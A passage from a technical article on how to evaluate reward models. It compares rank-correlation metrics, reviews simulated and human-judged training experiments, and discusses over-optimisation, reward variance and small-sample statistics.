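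The same 30 unresolved pairs would also leave a wide range of possible values for Athene's agreement with the true ranking. A tau of 0.82 corresponds to 17 pairs in the wrong order. If all 17 were among the unresolved pairs and the votes were wrong about them, the true tau would be 1. If the votes and the reward model agreed on all 30 unresolved pairs but both were wrong, the true tau would be 0.51. These are extreme cases, and the range may be narrower because the pairs must form a consistent ranking. The ordinary standard error for 20 models treats the human ranking as fixed, so it doesn't account for errors in the votes.

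Tau can overstate agreement on new prompts when the human and reward model rankings are based on the same answers, because their errors are then related. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, the reward models judged the same answers as the voters, so a language model that happened to receive easy prompts or produce unusually good answers would rise in both rankings. An evaluator can check for this by computing the human ranking from one half of the prompts and the reward model's ranking from the other.

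Computing tau only over resolved pairs removes most of the noise in the human ranking, but it also tends to raise tau, as leaving out close pairs of answers does. Anyone reporting this tau should therefore also give the number of excluded pairs. In the example with 30 unresolved pairs, a reward model could have a tau of 1 on the remaining 160 and still be no better than chance at separating language models of similar quality.

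## Simulated experiments with a known true reward

Human labels contain errors and disagreements, so a low tau may be due to the labels as much as to the reward model. Simulations avoid this problem by replacing human labels with the scores of one reward model, the "golden" model, which define which answers are better. Researchers train other reward models, the proxies, then optimise a language model on each proxy and score the resulting policy's answers with the golden model. They can then check whether the proxies that agree most with the golden model also produce the best policies.

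### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in Wen, Lou and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as reward models on about 105,000 preference comparisons from eight public datasets, and flipped a different share of the labels for each copy. The flips were nested, so training sets with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would disagree on 10% of their labels. They then used each reward model for best-of-n sampling, with n = 1,280, and for PPO training without a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The prompts were the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench.

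Each of the ten models took a turn as the golden model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 golden–proxy pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the proxy's accuracy with a measure they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{golden}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average golden score of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the original language model, and the other two policies come from optimising on the proxy and on the golden model. If the average score starts at 1 and rises to 3 with the golden model but only to 2.2 with the proxy, the ratio is 0.6. The paper uses the ratio to measure regret, although a higher value means a better policy.

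| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well accuracy works for choosing a single reward model. It is the average, over golden models, of one divided by the rank of the policy that results from the most accurate proxy. Choosing among nine proxies at random would give 0.31 on average, so choosing by accuracy helps, but the most accurate proxy is often not the best one.

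The 90 pairs are not independent because they reuse ten reward models. Accuracy is the same whichever member of a pair is golden, so there are only 45 accuracy values. For a rho of 0.75, 90 independent observations would give a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.83, while ten would give about 0.21 to 0.94. The true uncertainty is probably between these two.

The PPO result is also unstable. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, they found a rho of 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. Their main experiment, also without a penalty, had found 0.61. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes training more stable and therefore more predictable. That is plausible, but the two results without a penalty differ by 0.13, which is most of the apparent improvement.

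Besides flipping labels, the researchers trained reward models on different amounts of data and on language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when the amount of data varied than when the language model did.

### The choice of test answers

RewardBench contains answers from many language models, so Wen and colleagues tested whether answers from the language model being optimised would make accuracy more informative. These answers did not consistently help. The rho between accuracy and NDR fell from 0.75 with the original answers to 0.64 for best-of-n, but rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Answers from Vicuna-7B, an older model, gave 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.53 for PPO.

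The quality of the answers seemed to matter more than their origin. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the golden model ranked the preferred answer in the middle and the rejected one lower down. For PPO, it was most informative when the preferred answer ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle. The researchers attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that most of its answers end up in the range where the golden model gives high scores.

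Accuracy on one subject did not always correlate strongly with results on another. Best-of-n results on mathematics had a rho of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. PPO results on mathematics had a rho of just 0.15 even with accuracy on mathematics prompts.

### Comparing metrics with five answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues also sampled five answers per prompt and averaged tau, rho and other coefficients over the prompts. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and NDR. The ± figures show the spread over 64 test sets, each with newly sampled answers to the same prompts.

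| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Golden score of the proxy's top answer | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Reciprocal golden rank of that answer | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
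| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |

Xi, a coefficient defined below, leads tau by 0.012 for best-of-n and 0.002 for PPO. Both gaps are smaller than the spread across test sets, so an evaluator with a single test set could easily find the opposite order. The average over 64 test sets is more precise than a single result, so xi's lead for best-of-n may be real for these ten reward models. But all the test sets use the same ten reward models, so the spread does not indicate how the metrics would compare on other models.

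The rows for tau and accuracy provide another check, because without ties, average tau here is twice the accuracy minus 1. The two metrics must then rank the proxies identically and have the same correlation with NDR, but the published correlations differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Since the paper describes ties as rare, much of this difference probably comes from sampling. Xi's lead over tau is no larger, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer one of these coefficients to another.

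Using five answers per prompt instead of two had a clearer benefit, raising the correlation for accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03 and cutting the spread by more than half. This is partly because five answers give ten pairs per prompt instead of one. More answers per prompt still helped when the total number of answers was fixed, though less so in larger test sets. Wen and colleagues also fixed the number of pairwise judgements and simulated annotators who made Bradley–Terry errors. In that setting, more answers per prompt helped somewhat for best-of-n but not significantly for PPO.

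### Chatterjee's xi

Tau and rho measure whether one variable tends to rise with another, while xi measures whether one is a function of the other, as *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) explains. To calculate it, an evaluator puts the answers in order of their golden scores and writes down the rank that the proxy gives to each. Let $S$ be the sum of the jumps from each rank to the next, ignoring their direction. Without ties, the formula from Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, is

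$$\xi_n = 1 - \frac{3S}{n^2-1}.$$

If the proxy's scores depend closely on the golden scores, neighbouring answers have similar ranks and the sum is small. In large samples, xi approaches 0 if the two sets of scores are independent and 1 if the proxy's score is a function of the golden score. The earlier ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 have jumps of 1, 2, 2 and 1, so xi is 1 − 18/24 = 0.25.

The maximum of xi for $n$ answers is $(n-2)/(n+1)$, which is only 0.5 for five answers. Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels (2023), in *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation*, propose dividing xi by this maximum to reduce the bias in small samples. They also prove that xi reaches its maximum for both ascending and descending order. A proxy that exactly reversed the golden ranking would therefore get the same xi as a perfect one, although best-of-n sampling with it would always return the worst answer. This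 probably did little harm in the experiment above, because the ten reward models had learned from overlapping labels. For reward models of unknown quality, xi needs at least to be paired with a measure of the relationship's direction.

Dalitz and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap confidence intervals for xi almost never contained the true value on continuous data, and they recommend drawing smaller samples without replacement. This problem arises when xi is computed over one long list, so an evaluator who averages separate values over many prompts can still resample the prompts.

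### A reward model with normal noise

To explain how accuracy might predict the results of optimisation, Wen and colleagues write the proxy score as the golden score plus independent noise:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim N(0,\sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

An answer with a high proxy score probably owes part of it to favourable noise. If the proxy score is $c$, the expected golden score is $dc$, where

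$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

So $d$ is the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real. The researchers express accuracy as an integral that depends on $\sigma$ and $\sigma_r$ and evaluate it numerically. A closed form follows from Sheppard's theorem, which Xu and colleagues use to compare tau and rho. The derivation below combines results from the two papers, though neither paper contains it.

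1. The correlation between $r$ and $r^*$ is $\sigma_r/\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$, which equals $\sqrt d$.
2. For two independent answers, the differences in golden and proxy scores are also normal, with the same correlation.
3. By Sheppard's theorem, these differences have the same sign with probability $a = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d$. This is the accuracy.
4. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

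The same assumptions also determine NDR in best-of-n sampling. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Selecting by golden score raises the expected golden reward by $m_n\sigma_r$, and selecting by proxy score raises it by $d\,m_n\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$. NDR is the second gain divided by the first, which equals $\sqrt d$ for every n.

| Accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real | NDR in best-of-n |
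|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 |

At 75% accuracy, only half of the improvement in the proxy score is real, but the policy still gets 71% of the improvement that the golden model would have given.

If this model were correct, accuracy would determine NDR in best-of-n sampling, and their Spearman correlation would be 1 apart from sampling error and differences between the test answers and the policy's answers. The observed correlation was 0.75, and some golden–proxy pairs lay far from the predicted curve. The model also implies that stronger selection always raises the expected golden score, because $d$ is positive. Golden scores barely fell as n increased when the golden model was trained on unflipped labels, but when it was trained on 15% flipped labels, they eventually fell for nearly every proxy, even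 where accuracy was similar.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a decline in the gold score during reinforcement learning with checklist scores. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Independent normal noise cannot produce this pattern, so the errors must depend on the answers in a way that becomes more harmful as optimisation continues.

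### Errors at the top of the ranking

A small fraction of badly misranked answers can have this effect. Suppose the proxy scores the worst 1% of a language model's answers above all the others but orders the rest perfectly. About 2% of random pairs include one of these bad answers, so accuracy is 98% and tau is 0.96. By the normal-noise formula, more than 99% of any proxy gain would be real. Yet best-of-16 sampling would return a bad answer 15% of the time, best-of-128 72% of the time, and best-of-1,280 almost always.

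*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. It traces over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where a reward model has to separate excellent answers from merely great ones. The original language model rarely produces such answers, so an ordinary test set provides little evidence of how accurately the reward model scores them.

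The problem also appears in short lists. Answers A to E are ordered from best to worst. In the table, one proxy moves the best answer to last place, and another moves the worst answer to first place. Each proxy leaves the other four answers in order.

| | Best moved to last | Worst moved to first |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's order | B, C, D, E, A | E, A, B, C, D |
| Tau | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rho | 0 | 0 |
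| Xi | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Best-of-five returns | B, the second best | E, the worst |

Tau and rho give both proxies the same value because swapping the golden and proxy rankings turns the first case into the second. Any coefficient that treats the two rankings symmetrically must give them equal values, however much weight it puts on the top ranks. Xi isn't symmetric in this way, but it also gives equal values here because the jumps between neighbouring ranks are the same size in both cases.

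### Coefficients that favour the top

Average precision (AP) correlation avoids the symmetry by taking its weights from only one of the rankings. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) describes it as a weighted tau in which a pair has weight $1/(i-1)$, where $i$ is the position of the lower of the two items. With positions from the proxy's ranking, the proxy that moves the best answer to last place scores 0.50, and the one that moves the worst answer to first place scores −0.04. This order matches their usefulness for best-of-five sampling. With positions from the golden ranking, the two scores swap, so the less useful proxy scores higher. Averaging both versions, a common way to make the coefficient symmetric, gives each proxy 0.23.

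Other weighting schemes have drawbacks too. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, shows that when weights depend on both rankings, the average correlation between unrelated rankings can differ from zero. For example, when each of three items is weighted by one over its rank, summed across the two rankings, weighted tau averages −0.04 over the six possible orders. Lombardo proposes a transformation that restores an average of zero, but it requires the coefficient's mean and variance under random ordering, which an evaluator has to estimate by simulation for long lists.

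The choice of weights can also determine the result. Vigna ranked the pages of English Wikipedia by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, which also accounts for where the links come from. Ordinary tau between the two rankings was 0.75. It was 0.76 with weights that fall logarithmically with rank, 0.95 with weights of one over the rank, and 1.00 with weights of one over its square. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) reports that inverse-square weights gave the first rank a relative weight of about 0.61, which it describes as possibly excessive. Adding 2 to each rank before squaring reduced this to 0.28.

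In most of its subject areas, RewardBench 2 measures only whether a reward model ranks the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues note that guessing then succeeds only 25% of the time, which leaves more room between a weak reward model and a strong one. The disadvantage is that each prompt provides a single right-or-wrong result, while a complete ranking of four answers would provide six comparisons.

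Top-focused metrics did no better than tau in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The golden score of the proxy's top answer correlated with best-of-n results at 0.666, and that answer's reciprocal rank at 0.650, compared with 0.665 for tau. This is probably because the lists were too short to include the answers that determine best-of-n results. Best-of-1,280 sampling depends on answers in roughly the top thousandth of the proxy's ranking, and five random answers include one of these only about 0.4% of the time.

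### The spread of reward scores

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over answers from the current policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers to the same prompt. Accuracy depends on the sign of the difference between two scores, and variance on its size.

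Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers that of answers below it. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, these changes are tiny. The researchers prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the answers' scores at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. This lower bound doubles if the variance falls by a factor of eight. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided that the inaccurate model gives some good answer a much higher score than all others. Which reward model works best can therefore depend on the policy.

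In their main experiment, the researchers used a reward model called ArmoRM as the golden model. They trained five proxies on data with different proportions of answers from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Multiplying all scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so they first put the reward models on a common scale.

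| Proxy's training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Constructed from ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the constructed model raised the golden reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. For roughly the first two epochs, one proxy raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. After one epoch, the gain in golden reward correlated with reward variance (rho = 0.71) more strongly than with accuracy on the policy's answers (0.20), and it correlated negatively with accuracy on other answers (−0.54). The advantage of the less accurate proxies shrank over longer training, because the golden reward levelled off sooner with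 them and could fall.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and random rankings would give a rho of 0.71 or more about 7% of the time. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained proxies in exactly the same order, so those ranks cannot show which of the two matters. The contrast depends on the constructed model, which proves that accuracy is not always enough, but not that accurate reward models with low variance are common in practice.

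The result also applies only to reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. RewardBench 2 includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model's result on these prompts depends partly on whether the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers exceeds the differences among its scores for the correct ones.

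### Errors that help training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same group, show that some ranking errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a golden reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start. Training on the golden reward first moves the policy towards the mediocre answer. Once the policy gives that answer almost every time, the updates become very small and progress stalls. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay, although the proxy's ranking is less accurate.

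Other errors hardly matter, including most errors on answers that the policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's current average, since training will usually move the policy away from those answers anyway.

They trained four small language models with each of 13 existing reward models, again using ArmoRM as the golden model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the golden reward gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 unrelated reward models, rho has a standard error of 0.29, so none of the positive correlations is clearly different from zero. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

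These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The studies used different training algorithms and policies, but the choice of reward models may explain much of the gap. Ten copies of one model with increasing label noise differ mainly in one way, which accuracy measures well. Existing reward models differ in their training data, underlying language models and score distributions, so two models with the same accuracy may make very different errors.

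### What a simulated person leaves out

A golden model gives each answer one fixed score, so its preferences never form cycles or change over time, and there is no disagreement between annotators. Researchers can add random errors, as Wen and colleagues did when they tested annotation budgets, but Bradley–Terry errors do not include a shared bias or a minority with different tastes. Even in the tests with flipped labels, researchers created the disagreements at random, whereas people usually disagree for reasons.

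The golden model may also share flaws with the proxies. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, all ten reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same prompts and answers. If they all overrate long answers, a policy that becomes long-winded will score higher under both the proxy and the golden model, even though people would not see an improvement. This risk grows as optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data, because the golden model's scores are least reliable there as a substitute for human judgement.

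The negative results are more likely than the exact correlations to apply to human preferences. A perfectly accurate reward model that trains policies slowly is a counterexample whatever the source of the true reward, but a rho of 0.75 depends on the particular golden model, proxies and policies. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another golden model and with a GPT model as the judge, so their results do not depend on ArmoRM alone. However, results from these replacements don't show whether people would prefer the trained policies.

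## Experiments that train language models and compare the results

The simulated experiments used a golden reward model to judge whether training had improved a policy. Using human judges takes far more work, because someone has to train a separate language model with each reward model and then collect enough votes to tell the results apart. Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models in a study released in 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They found that pairwise accuracy predicted which reward models would produce the best language models, while Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho over 20 language models had almost no predictive value. This is a serious problem for judging reward models by system-level rank correlation, but the finding rests on nine data points, and several later studies have even fewer.

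### Nine reward models, one base model

The researchers used each of nine reward models to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics, and had the language model write 16 answers to each. Each reward model then scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then trained the language model on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs depend only on the order of the scores, so the gaps between scores, which can slow down reinforcement learning, have no effect here.

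Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model turned these votes into Arena scores. The best and worst of the nine scored 44 points apart, which means people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

The next table compares these scores with three results from the researchers' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Vote accuracy and tau come from the 16,038 human comparisons of 20 language models described earlier. Same-model accuracy comes from a separate test in which the reward model must pick the correct answer from two that the same language model gave to a question with a checkable solution.

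| Reward model | Vote accuracy | Same-model accuracy | Tau over 20 models | Arena score after training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.82 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.78 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.57 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.52 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.77 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
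| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.72 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.84 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.56 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.68 | 1172 (1163–1180) |
| Pearson correlation with Arena score | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without further training, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. The correlations in the last row are calculated from the published scores. The same calculation for rho over the 20 language models gives −0.05. Frick and colleagues' main figure is 0.77, and they got 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training.

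They attribute the failure of tau and rho to granularity. Accuracy is calculated from every individual preference, whereas a ranking of 20 language models compresses thousands of judgements into 20 positions. A measure of intermediate granularity, which compares each language model's win rates against every other, had some predictive value, but less than accuracy.

### What averaging over many battles removes

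Suppose a reward model gives the answers of language model $m$ an average score of $u_m$, and let $e_m$ be the amount by which one particular answer departs from that average. In a battle between models $m$ and $k$, the reward model prefers the first answer if

$$(u_m - u_k) + (e_m - e_k) > 0.$$

The $e$ terms average out over many battles, so the ranking of the language models depends on the $u$ terms. In training, both answers come from the same language model, so the $u$ terms cancel and only the $e$ terms matter. System-level tau therefore measures a part of the scores that training doesn't use. Vote accuracy depends on both parts, so it has at least some connection with the training result.

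In the extreme case, a judge could ignore the answers' content, recognise which language model wrote each one, and always pick the stronger model's answer. If the stronger model wins 60% of human votes on average, this judge has a tau of 1 and an accuracy of 60%, which is higher than that of three of the nine reward models. It would be useless for DPO, because it could only guess which of two answers from the same model was better.

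A reward model can rank two language models correctly even if it picks the better one's answers only slightly more often. For example, it might pick the better model's answers in 52.5% of battles and the other's in 47.5%. With about 1,600 battles per language model, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 percentage points, so the reward model would put the two in the right order more than 99% of the time.

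Two rows of the table fit this account well. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest tau of the nine reward models and the lowest accuracy on both tests, and the language model trained with it scored slightly lower than it had before that training. OffsetBias has the lowest tau but the second-highest same-model accuracy, and the language model trained with it clearly improved. InternLM2-20B fits less well, because it ranked third on same-model accuracy but the language model trained with it ranked near the bottom.

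A reward model's bias towards certain models' answers can also lower its tau without doing much harm to the language model trained with it. When people preferred the shorter of two answers, InternLM2-7B agreed with them only 46% of the time, compared with 62% overall, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed 55% of the time, compared with 57% overall. A bias towards long answers moves wordy language models up the ranking, which probably contributed to InternLM2-7B's tau of 0.57. The language model trained with InternLM2-7B finished third both before and after the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, so people weren't simply rewarding longer answers.

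### How much nine reward models can establish

For nine independent reward models, the Fisher transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.95 around a Pearson correlation of 0.77, and −0.66 to 0.66 around a correlation of zero. For the correlations in the table, the intervals are 0.08 to 0.93 for vote accuracy and −0.63 to 0.69 for tau. These intervals are wide enough that accuracy could be a poor predictor and tau a fairly good one.

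The next table gives the smallest correlation that differs significantly from zero in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Number of reward models | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.666 |

With five reward models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings agree perfectly or are exactly reversed. There are 120 possible orders, so chance produces one of those two results 1.7% of the time. Including the next most extreme values, ±0.9, would raise this to 8.3%. In Frick and colleagues' data, the correlation between vote accuracy and Arena scores is significant by the Pearson test (r = 0.71) but narrowly misses significance by the rank test (rho = 0.67).

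Whether accuracy predicts better than tau is a separate question. Both correlations use the same nine reward models and the same Arena scores, and Williams' test allows for this. Let $r_A$ and $r_\tau$ be the correlations of accuracy and tau with the Arena score, $r_{A\tau}$ the correlation between accuracy and tau, and $\bar r$ the average of $r_A$ and $r_\tau$. The test statistic is

$$t = (r_A - r_\tau)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{A\tau})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D + \bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{A\tau})^3}},$$

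$$D = 1 - r_A^2 - r_\tau^2 - r_{A\tau}^2 + 2\,r_A r_\tau r_{A\tau}.$$

Accuracy and tau have a correlation of only 0.20 across the nine reward models, which gives $D = 0.47$ and $t = 1.74$ with six degrees of freedom ($p = 0.13$). Comparing accuracy with rho gives $p = 0.08$. The results favour accuracy but don't rule out chance. With the same three correlations, significance at the 5% level would have required at least 13 reward models.

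A few reward models also strongly affect the results. Without Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.65 for accuracy and 0.27 for tau, a much smaller gap. Without the two Athene models, which share a developer and took the first two places, the correlation falls to 0.28 for accuracy and −0.52 for tau. Accuracy has the higher correlation in both cases, but how well it predicts the Arena score depends heavily on the Athene models.

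Noise in the Arena votes would lower a correlation by only about 4%. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the standard deviation between the nine trained models is 17, so noise accounts for about 8% of the variance. It still makes some models hard to rank. The intervals around the scores overlap for 17 of the 36 pairs, and the order of the last four models is unclear. The intervals also don't cover differences between training runs, and a second run with the same reward model might have scored differently.

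Measurement error is probably a bigger problem for tau than for vote accuracy. Vote accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and its standard deviation between reward models is 3 points. Tau over 20 language models has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.12 in this range, and its standard deviation between reward models is 0.12. Some of that error is common to all nine reward models because they ranked the same language models, but the rest pulls tau's correlation with any outcome towards zero.

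The highest correlations in the study need extra caution because they are the largest of 74. Frick and colleagues compared seven measures across seven categories of human votes, and five more measures across five benchmarks. Even if ten independent measures had no relation to the Arena scores, the largest of their correlations over nine reward models would average about 0.5. The 0.71 for overall accuracy is less suspect than the 0.80 for accuracy on the weakest categories, because overall accuracy is the usual measure.

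### More reward models and a wider range

Malik and colleagues used a much larger sample of 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. If the reward models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.82 to 0.91. Many are closely related, but even if they provided only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the interval would run from 0.70 to 0.95. This is far stronger evidence than any of the smaller studies provides, although it concerns selecting answers rather than training.

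The two studies also chose their reward models differently. Frick and colleagues picked popular models with high scores on RewardBench because these would be the hardest to tell apart. Malik and colleagues wanted a wide range of scores, and the reward models they trained included deliberately poor ones, for which they flipped preference labels. A narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. If $r$ is the correlation in the full range and the selected models have a fraction $u$ of the original standard deviation, the expected correlation is approximately

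$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r$ = 0.87 and $u$ = 1/3, this gives 0.51. A benchmark may therefore be useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among the leading ones, which is usually what developers want to do. This kind of selection may also help explain why RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

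The benchmark predicted much less when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies close to 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained with DPO. The researchers reported the best intermediate checkpoint from several training settings. That choice probably adds to the levelling off, because a reward model that improves a policy and then ruins it is judged only by the policy's best checkpoint.

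Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than this. They started from a Llama Instruct model, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. Both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model but were trained differently afterwards. The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 on the benchmark and the best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2, so a developer who chose the higher score would have picked the worse reward model for this policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The drop from a mismatched starting model persisted with a weaker KL penalty.

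Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. Another benchmark would not have helped, because across these 17 reward models the scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Benchmarks can give reward models similar scores and still all fail to measure the same factor in training.

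Building the reward model and the policy from the same model doesn't guarantee success either. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B came from the same Llama model as the policy, but the policy was no better after training than before. The match between reward model and policy may matter less in DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, than in PPO, which keeps generating new ones.

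### A correlation that depends on one reward model

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They noticed that such a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason. For example, it might choose an answer for its bullet points when the answer is better because it shows more empathy. Their fidelity score counts a judgement as correct only if the choice is right and the reasons match a reference explanation. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, partly from human comments where these existed, and also decided whether the reasons matched.

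Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate Qwen3-8B policies with reinforcement learning. The reward models' ordinary accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on all three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average over eight benchmarks improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that failed the check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

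Across seven reward models, the policies' average results on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the fidelity score and 0.37 with ordinary accuracy. The seven models are three versions of Qwen3-8B, three versions of Qwen3-14B, and RRM-32B. The last two columns of the table omit RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
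| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

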